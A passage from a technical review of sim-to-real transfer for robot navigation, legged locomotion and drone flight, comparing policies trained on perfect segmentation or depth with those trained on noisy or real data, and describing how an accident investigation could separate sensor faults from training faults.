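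The system trained on true labels also ran on a small wheeled robot with a real camera. It succeeded in 9 of 12 searches in a home and 12 of 20 in an office, while the same design trained on other data succeeded in 7 of 12 and 8 of 20. The physical trials did not include a version trained on predicted labels, so they show only that a system trained on true labels can sometimes succeed with a real recognition network.

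Two earlier results fit the simulated comparison. When Gervet and colleagues gave their modular system true labels in simulation, its uncorrected success rate rose by 10 points. Min and colleagues trained exploration policies on either true labels or labels predicted by their own recognition network, then tested them with two different recognition networks. The policy trained on predicted labels succeeded in 60.0% and 64.4% of episodes. The same kind of policy trained on true labels succeeded in 56.3% and 58.8%, but these figures may be too low because the researchers suspect a mismatch between that policy and their version of the navigation software. A different design, also trained on true labels, does not have this problem and succeeded in 59.0% and 63.4% of episodes, one point below the policy trained on predicted labels in both tests.

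All these systems turn labels into a map before the learned policy receives them. The map combines many frames and reduces each object to a few 5 cm squares, which removes most of the fine detail that a policy could exploit. An end-to-end policy that receives a segmented image at every step can more easily learn to depend on perfect labels.

### An end-to-end policy trained on true labels

*SEMNAV* (Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) trained a home-navigation policy on about 77,000 human demonstrations, using the simulator's own segmentation labels. The labels divide objects into 40 categories, and the policy receives them as a coloured image. One version receives only the labels, while others also receive the ordinary colour image. In simulation, the labels-only version succeeded in 72.9% of episodes, compared with 60.9% for PirlNav, which uses only the ordinary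 colour image.

The researchers then damaged only the labels in a version that uses both labels and colour, without retraining it. They ran 2,000 episodes per condition.

| Errors added to the labels in testing | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| Distorted borders | 74.5% |
| 10% chance of relabelling each category | 73.3% |
| 30% chance of relabelling each category | 69.9% |
| Patches of wrong labels | 69.0% |
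| Borders, 10% relabelling and patches together | 64.1% |

The policy performed almost as well without the sharp borders of rendered labels. Patches with false labels did more harm, perhaps because a few pixels labelled "sofa" in a bathroom suggest the wrong room. All the errors together lowered performance by 12 points.

Without a policy trained on damaged labels, we cannot say how much of those 12 points reflects dependence rather than lost information. The relabelling may also have been too easy to overcome, because it changed repeatedly during an episode and the policy could use its memory to discount a brief mistake. A real recognition network may mistake the same sofa for a bed from every angle.

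Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán and colleagues then tested the approach in three real houses. Their robot, a TurtleBot 2, used a recognition network trained on real indoor images. It searched once for each of five objects in each house, starting at least 10 m away with the target out of view. The version that had performed best in simulation, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded in 11 of 15 runs (73%), close to its 78% in simulation. The robot could not reach the bed in the first house, so it succeeded in 11 of the 14 runs where success was possible. Because there were only 15 runs, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

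In the first house, PirlNav failed all five runs, while three versions of SEMNAV each succeeded in three of five. One version received labels without the colour image, a test that Gervet and colleagues had suggested as future work. Its successes suggest that an end-to-end policy can work in a real home if its input changes less between simulation and reality. Five runs are too few to rank the versions or measure their advantage over PirlNav.

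One failure came from the robot's limited mobility, not from labels or images. When told to find the bed in the first house, SEMNAV tried to climb the stairs. Beds are often upstairs and the simulated agent could climb, but the TurtleBot could not. In the third house, the robot collided with a sofa while searching for a bed. The researchers attribute the collision to the recognition network, which often confused sofas with beds.

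There is little evidence so far that training a navigation policy on perfect labels makes it depend on them. For map-based systems, the direct comparison showed no measurable effect. SEMNAV shows that an end-to-end policy trained on true labels can still succeed with a real recognition network, though it may depend on perfect labels to a lesser degree.

### When the recognition network learns from the simulator

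Unlike a policy trained on true labels, a recognition network trained on rendered images has to learn what objects look like from the renderer. It also learns any mistakes in the simulator's labels. People label scanned homes by hand, so even "perfect" segmentation can contain errors, as in the 157 episodes with unlabelled targets.

Min and colleagues made two versions of a network trained on ordinary photographs. They trained the first on 75,000 labelled images from the simulator. They trained the second without labels, by making its internal descriptions of simulated views of the same spot similar. Televisions had no label in some scans, and the first version learned to leave them out. Its score for televisions in simulation fell from 32.7 before the extra training to 14.5, on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap with the labels. The second version's score rose to 41.5.

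The first version had also learned to handle the scans' torn surfaces and missing textures. This gave it an advantage in simulation, but when the researchers removed images with obvious faults, both versions scored 53.1. On real images, the first version scored 58.8, the original network 61.1, and the second version 61.9. That test used only five labelled images from one home, so these differences are uncertain. Gervet and colleagues measured a much larger drop in the same direction, from 0.45 to 0.10.

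For policies 1 and 2, then, some of the reliance on simulated images may have been in the recognition network rather than in the policy that chose the moves. An engineer can correct this in a modular system by replacing that network, but an end-to-end policy also needs retraining because it has adapted to the old network's labels, including its typical mistakes.

### Pretrained encoders and practice in simulation

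A later study, *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues, 2025), trained one policy design on either simulated or real images and tested both versions on the same robot. The task was easier than searching for an object. A person first drives the robot along a 5 to 25 m route while it records a picture every 5 seconds. The policy then has to repeat the route by steering towards each picture in turn, using only the robot's colour camera.

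The policy processes images with Theia, a small pretrained encoder that learned to reproduce the outputs of several large vision networks. The researchers froze the encoder so that training on rendered images could not alter it. They trained the simulation version with DAgger, a method that lets the student policy control the robot part of the time and records what an expert would do wherever the student ends up. This teaches the policy to recover from its own mistakes. The version trained on real data could only copy recorded journeys.

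| Training images | Samples | Success on the robot, 63 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.2 million | 44% |
| Simulated | 1.2 million | 22% |
| Simulated | 12 million | 75% |

With ten times as much data, the policy trained in the simulator beat the one trained on real images by 31 points. With equal amounts of data, the policy trained on real images did better. The comparison therefore shows that a simulator's larger supply of data and its opportunities for practice can outweigh the difference in appearance between rendered and real images, not that rendered images are better for training. The test sites may also have favored the simulator-trained policy, because the researchers used only indoor routes to stay close to the simulated homes.

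To separate the effect of the encoder from that of the training method, Suomela and colleagues trained more policies on 12 million simulated samples and ran each 30 times on the robot. EfficientNet, in the last row, is an encoder trained to classify photographs.

| Frozen encoder | Training method | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theia, main version | DAgger | 91% | 80% |
| Theia, main version | Copying the expert only | 87% | 23% |
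| Theia, another version | DAgger | 91% | 60% |
| EfficientNet | DAgger | 79% | 13% |

The first two policies had the same encoder and simulator, and their scores in simulation differed by only 4 points, but the first succeeded more than three times as often as the second on the robot. Small errors probably build up faster on a real robot, and the second policy had never learned to correct them. The student project with the five-fingered hand found something similar when it disturbed the robot during demonstrations.

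The encoder also mattered. EfficientNet was pretrained on real photographs and also kept frozen, but policies using it succeeded in only four of 30 runs. Pretraining on photographs was therefore not enough, and the researchers attribute Theia's advantage to the wider range of visual tasks behind it. They do not show whether Theia removes the cues peculiar to rendered images or makes real images more familiar to the rest of the policy.

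These results weaken Gervet and colleagues' 2022 argument that policies working directly on colour images do not transfer because they fit the simulator's images too closely. Suomela and colleagues trained a policy on colour images from the same simulator, Habitat, and it transferred well. The 2022 policies learned to process colour images without a pretrained encoder, and policy 4 learned only by copying people. Either difference could have contributed to policy 4's failures.

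Lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation, since policies 1 to 3 had practised through reinforcement learning and succeeded only once in 30 real episodes between them. A policy that can follow a recorded route may also still fail to find a toilet in an unfamiliar house, because it must also recognise the toilet, explore and decide when to stop. To find out how much the encoder alone would have helped in 2022, someone would have to put a frozen encoder like Theia into policy 4, keep that policy's demonstrations and training method, and repeat the 60 searches.

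## Reports from walking and flying robots that use depth cameras

A home-navigation robot can pause between moves, but a walking robot commits its weight to each foothold, and a drone flying at 10 m/s covers a metre in a tenth of a second. Teams building these robots mostly publish working systems and describe how they altered the depth images to make them work. Few have also tested the same robot with a policy trained on clean depth, so it is often unclear which change mattered.

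### A noise recipe for a four-legged robot

Rudin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Parkour in the wild*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal D to climb, jump and crouch its way over boxes, gaps and rubble. Nine teacher policies, one for each kind of terrain, learned from nearly perfect maps of ground height. A single student policy learned to copy them using four depth cameras, and then improved through reinforcement learning in simulation. The cameras were RealSense D435i units, which lose data around edges, on some surfaces and at close range. The researchers considered it impractical to simulate the stereo matching that causes these gaps, so they imitated the results. They rendered exact depth at 48 by 32 pixels and altered it in this order:

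1. Cut off all distances at 2 m. Readings below 0.15 m count as empty, and empty pixels also get the value 2 m.
2. Find edges, where depth changes sharply, and randomly empty the pixels around them or swap them with their neighbours.
3. Empty whole patches, chosen by a smooth random pattern that changes slowly over time.
4. Empty the leftmost one to five columns, to imitate the blind spot of stereo matching at short range.
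5. Blur the whole image.

The robot's real depth images were cut off at the same distance as the simulated ones, shrunk, cropped, and given the same blur. The blur removes the sharp steps in depth that only a renderer produces, so the policy can't learn to use them. Blurring both sets of images also makes the real ones look more like those the policy saw in training.

The slow change in step 3 matters because a policy with memory can use earlier frames to fill in holes that flicker. If a tenth of the pixels are missing and the simulator picks new holes for every frame, a given pixel is missing in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 cases. If the holes stay put, the chance is close to one in ten. The policy received 15 depth images per second, so five frames lasted a third of a second, long enough for the robot to misplace a foot. The ACT experiments simulated flickering holes.

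Rudin and colleagues took the robot to search-and-rescue training grounds with piles of rubble it had never seen. They report that it coped with tall grass, reflections and direct sunlight, but they give no success rates for these runs and did not test a policy trained with less noise. The robot often stumbled on obstacles before getting over them, and sometimes had to bump into a table before it crouched. The researchers conclude that the policy relies on the robot's sense of its own body when vision fails. They would like a less aggressive noise model that gives the policy more precise information, but acknowledge that they cannot tell a perception error from a badly chosen movement.

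One of the researchers' observations isolates a cause of failure. They let the robot walk slowly up to a box until it was too close for the camera to measure. The robot climbed the box if they told it to continue at once, but walked into it if it first stood there for a few seconds. The camera gave no new information in either case, so the difference came from how long the policy could retain earlier camera data. More realistic noise in simulation would not supply the missing information.

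The teacher that climbed boxes had learned to stand very close to them, because its map showed the top of the box from anywhere. After further training by reinforcement learning with simulated cameras, the student stopped farther away and tilted its body to bring the top into view.

### Heavy masking on a humanoid

In *VisualMimic*, Yin, Ze and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to lift, push and kick boxes and to dribble a football. Its D435i camera produced very noisy depth images, so they smoothed the real images across space and time. The smoothed images still differed greatly from the simulated ones, so they also covered parts of the simulated images during training.

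The researchers put a white patch in the bottom left corner of each training image with a probability of 20%. They also added up to six rectangles, each with a probability of 10%, in white, black or a random grey. A single rectangle could cover a quarter of the 80 by 45 pixel image. If these draws were independent, about 57% of the training images contained at least one patch or rectangle. The researchers also rotated the simulated camera by up to 5 degrees because the robot's neck was not firmly fixed.

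According to the paper, the robot behaved unstably without the masking, and adding it fixed the problem. The paper gives no failure counts and does not test the masks separately. The same camera was good enough after the change, so missing information was not the main cause. With the masks, the policy may have learned not to depend on any one region of the image, or it may only have become used to large blank areas.

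Grey rectangles were enough here, even though they look little like the holes in a real camera's depth images, whereas procedural noise did not help Zhou and colleagues' grasping arm. The difference may be that a humanoid can push a box almost as tall as itself knowing only roughly where it is, while a gripper needs a more precise position to close around a lemon.

### Where a 56-point gain comes from

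The strongest figure for depth noise in walking robots comes from *Now You See That*, the paper on humanoid walking that simulates stereo holes. *DAWN*, a later paper by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), cites it as a gain of 56 percentage points from eight depth augmentations. The original figures, 43.0% and 98.9%, both come from a simulator.

To imitate a real camera, the researchers trained CycleGAN, an image-translation network, on unpaired depth images from the simulator and from real use. They used it only to test the policies, which walked in the physics simulator but received translated images. The test terrains were a 45 cm gap, a 40 cm platform and stairs with 15 cm steps. On each terrain, 1,024 simulated robots ran 100 episodes, and the averages cover five training runs.

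The policy that scored 43.0% is labelled "No Augmentation", but its training images contained light random noise and were missing one pixel in a thousand. Two of the eight augmentations, clipping and cropping, are ordinary preprocessing rather than noise. The others simulate stereo holes, lens distortion, noise that grows with distance, smooth noise patterns, errors of up to 10% in overall scale, and dead or saturated pixels. The researchers also varied the camera's position and the delay of its images.

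| Depth images in training | Success |
|---|---|
| Light random noise only | 43.0% |
| Distance-dependent noise and preprocessing only | 58.0% |
| Everything | 98.9% |
| Everything except stereo holes | 90.4% |
| Everything except distance-dependent noise | 92.1% |
| Everything except calibration errors | 94.5% |
| Everything except preprocessing | 95.6% |
| Everything except smooth noise patterns | 96.2% |
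| Everything except lens distortion | 96.9% |

Stereo holes matter most, which agrees with the ACT experiments. But the six single removals lowered performance by only 27.7 points in total, about half of the 56. Either the augmentations can partly substitute for one another, or the weakest policy was worse for some further reason. One possible reason is a training objective that makes the network process clean and degraded images alike. It can contribute little when the noise is light, because the two kinds of image then differ little. Removing it from the full method lowered performance by 5.5 points.

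A measurement of power gives better evidence that the images caused the failures, because it compares each policy with itself, with the same physics and different images. The lightly trained policy used 70.9% more mechanical power with translated images than with clean ones (517 W, up from roughly 300 W), while the full method used 5.8% more. It is less certain how well CycleGAN imitates the camera, since it may add faults of its own or preserve traces of the exact depth.

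On a real humanoid, the full method succeeded in 88 of 90 trials. The researchers did not run the weaker policies on the robot, so the 56-point difference has not been tested on hardware. Both failures occurred on the way down stairs. The researchers note that a small error is harder to correct during a descent. They also note that the edge of the current step partly hides the next foothold, so the robot is again missing information.

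### Training a world model to reconstruct clean depth

Choi and colleagues object to the post-processing filters that many teams apply to real depth data, and they wanted a policy that doesn't need them. The D435i's software offers six types of filter with 12 to 24 settings that affect one another, and papers seldom report the values used.

Their starting point was World Model-based Perception (WMP), an earlier system for four-legged robots. A world model is a network that learns to predict what the robot's sensors will register next. In WMP, an encoder compresses each observation into a short code z, a recurrent network keeps a running memory h, and a decoder reconstructs the observation from both. The policy acts on h. WMP's encoder and decoder both work with clean depth in training, whereas DAWN gives the encoder a noisy image and requires the decoder to produce the clean one. Its loss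 is the average of

−ln p(x_clean | z_noisy, h) + β KL[q(z_noisy | h, x_noisy) ‖ p(z | h)]

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the clean observation badly. The second term measures the difference between two distributions, and is large when the code contains a lot of information that can't be predicted from the memory. Random noise is unpredictable and doesn't help reconstruct the clean image, so storing it in the code only raises the loss.

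DAWN also has a contrastive objective, which pulls the codes for the clean and noisy versions of a scene together and pushes those of different scenes apart. Neither change adds computation on the robot.

The simulated noise shifts distances by about 1 cm, removes up to 60% of the pixels at sharp edges and adds false specks in the distance. The table gives success in simulation at the hardest level of stairs, gaps and steps, calculated from the differences reported in the paper. The last column gives the number of successes in ten outdoor trials each on 18 cm stairs, a 70 cm gap and a 45 cm step, using a real Unitree Go1.

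| Training | Simulation | Simulation, doubled noise | Robot outdoors: stairs, gap, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMP, clean depth | 74.2% | 56.7% | 6, 3, 5 |
| WMP, noisy depth | 76.7% | not stated | 7, 4, 5 |
| Noisy depth, contrastive objective only | 81.3% | not stated | not tested |
| Noisy depth, clean reconstruction only | 82.4% | not stated | not tested |
| DAWN (both) | 88.2% | 81.7% | 8, 6, 7 |

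Adding noise to the training images raised success by 2.5 points. On top of that, reconstruction alone added 5.7 points, the contrastive objective alone added 4.6, and the two together added 11.5. Choi and colleagues describe the combined gain as greater than the sum of the separate gains, but the difference is 1.2 points over three training runs and may be due to chance.

In the indoor trials, with the camera's filters switched off, all three systems succeeded in at least 90% of trials at every level, including the one trained only on clean depth. This is the most surprising result given the robot-arm studies. A robot can sometimes manage such obstacles by feel, but a blind policy crossed gaps in only 26.2% of simulated attempts, averaged over all difficulties, so the policy trained on clean depth was probably using real depth successfully. A policy trained this way can work with a real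 sensor, at least when the obstacle has large edges and the light is good.

The two systems' results diverged outdoors, where sunlight interferes with the camera's infrared pattern. In the three hardest tests combined, DAWN succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and clean-trained WMP in 14. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 12% of the time. DAWN also did better in simulation, which makes its advantage here more believable. That advantage suggests that the sunlit images still contained information that WMP failed to use. The paper describes the method as independent of any particular noise model, but the training noise imitates the D435i, and testing on other sensors is left to future work.

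Some teams clean the real depth image instead, as Liu and colleagues did for robot arms. *LadderMan* (2026), which describes a humanoid that climbs ladders, computes depth on the real robot with Fast-FoundationStereo, a pretrained stereo network. The policy's training images needed only slight noise and 5% missing pixels. The paper treats differences between real and simulated ladders as a separate problem that a cleaner depth image does not solve.

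### From misjudged gates to stereo-matched depth in flight

*Learning Visuomotor Policies for Aerial Navigation Using Cross-Modal Representations* (Bonatti, Madaan and colleagues, 2019) gave an early warning about flying robots, though its drones used a colour camera. The drones learned in simulation to fly through a series of square gates. In one version, a network estimated the distance and direction of the next gate, and a policy steered using these estimates. In another, the network compressed each image into ten numbers from which it could recover both the gate's position and the image itself.

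The two networks were almost equally accurate in simulation, with average distance errors of 0.41 and 0.39 m. On a real S-shaped track with eight gates, the regression network passed an average of 2.3 gates and the cross-modal network passed 7.8. The paper gives distance estimates for four real images.

| True distance | Regression | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4.67 m | 2.16 m |
| 4 m | 5.50 m | 3.78 m |
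| 6 m | 6.68 m | 6.10 m |
| 8 m | 9.13 m | 8.77 m |

Both versions used the same camera, so its images contained enough information to judge the distance. The real gates differed from the simulated ones in width and colour. A wrong width alone would multiply every estimate by about the same factor, but the regression estimates are 2.3 times too large at 2 m and only 1.1 times too large at 6 m. The network must have responded to something else in the real images. Bonatti and colleagues suggest that it had fitted details of the simulated images, but they did not identify any.

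They also trained a cross-modal version with an additional 20,000 unlabelled real images and expected it to do better. It averaged 5.0 gates on the S-shaped track, fewer than the version trained only in simulation. Its steering policy had still learned from simulated images alone, and they suspect this mismatch caused the drop.

Two years later, in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) trained with depth images computed by running a matching algorithm on rendered stereo pairs, instead of using colour images or exact depth. The algorithm, which Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) identify in *Stereo-Planner* as semi-global matching, looks for disparities that make the two images agree and penalises differences in disparity between neighbouring pixels. As in Zhang and colleagues' simulator, the holes and errors come from the matching, so they are realistic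 only to the extent that the rendered textures are about as hard to match as real ones.

The team trained the policy among simple simulated trees, cylinders and cubes, then flew it 56 times in forests, snow, ruins and other real places. It never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s. In natural surroundings it succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s and in 60% at 10 m/s. Both failures at 7 m/s happened because the drone was turning so fast that obstacles came into view very late. Most failures at 10 m/s were near openings less than a metre wide, and the researchers mention that aerodynamics, falling battery power and motion blur become bigger problems at that speed. All these flights used stereo-matched depth, so they show that it was sufficient but not how a policy trained on exact depth would have performed.

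Walking robots rarely use the same method because stereo matching takes too much computing time. Choi and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once, each with ten new depth images per second. The fast stereo matcher that Zhang and colleagues wrote processes a little over 200 image pairs per second, so it would need more than three minutes for each simulated second, though it would process tiny images faster. *ADEPT* (2025) nevertheless matched simulated infrared pairs for wheeled and four-legged robots, and used the resulting depth to build noisy terrain maps.

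Shen and colleagues list later flight systems that use low-resolution depth, which hides fine differences between simulated and real images, and others that replace the colour image with optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the scene. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, used stereo depth and relied on domain randomization. Their policy flew outdoors on a type of drone it had not trained with. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) uses no domain randomization and instead simplifies noisy real depth to match the idealised depth used in training.

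*Stereo-Planner* uses two colour images instead of a depth image. It passes them through an encoder taken from Depth Anything V3, a large network pretrained on many kinds of images, and plans a path from the encoder's output. In simulated forest and industrial scenes with unfamiliar textures and lighting, it succeeded in 95% of flights at a commanded 8 m/s, and a real drone reached nearly that speed. Holes in depth images no longer affect the drone, but its safety now depends on whether the encoder represents rendered and real scenes the same way.

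### Reading success reports and accident reports

A successful deployment shows that a set of changes was sufficient for one robot, one camera and certain places, but not that each change was necessary. Rudin and colleagues used memory, five kinds of image degradation, varied camera delays and a second stage of training, and any of these might be unnecessary.

A successful run may not show that the depth image was useful. In Choi and colleagues' simulation, a policy without a camera crossed slopes in 98.9% of attempts and stairs in 74.6%. A video of a robot climbing stairs is therefore weaker evidence about the robot's vision than a video of it crossing a gap. A count of successes also omits stumbles from which the robot recovers.

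Unpublished failures make it harder to judge a noise recipe. If a recipe worked for one team in five and only that team published, the only published result would be a success. The remark in *VisualMimic* about unstable behaviour is therefore valuable, even though it gives no numbers.

The falls and crashes in these papers happened during planned trials, so they cannot show whether a robot in ordinary use has caused an accident because its policy depended on artificially clean depth. An accident report could show this only if it recorded more than the outcome. For example, if a delivery robot walked off a loading dock with a wet, shiny floor, the statement "The robot failed to detect the edge" would fit three explanations equally well: the policy relied on simulation artifacts, the input was unfamiliar, or the sensor data lacked the necessary information.

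To tell whether the camera or the policy's training was the reason a robot failed to stop at an edge, investigators would need the raw depth images from the last few seconds, the processed images that the policy received, and the camera's filter settings. They would also need the robot's commands and joint readings with matching time stamps, a copy of the policy, and a description of the depth images it trained on. They could then fill in the distances missing from the last images and replay them to the policy. If the policy now stopped at the edge, the missing distances had contributed to the failure. If a second policy, trained on images with realistic holes, stopped when given the original images, the camera had recorded enough and the training was at fault.

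The investigators would need one more test to tell whether the policy relied on an artifact or failed because the input was unfamiliar. In simulated images of the same dock, they could soften the dock's perfectly sharp edge and leave everything else as it was in training. If the policy then walked off the simulated dock too, it had probably depended on the sharp edge, especially if equally strong changes elsewhere in the image had no such effect.
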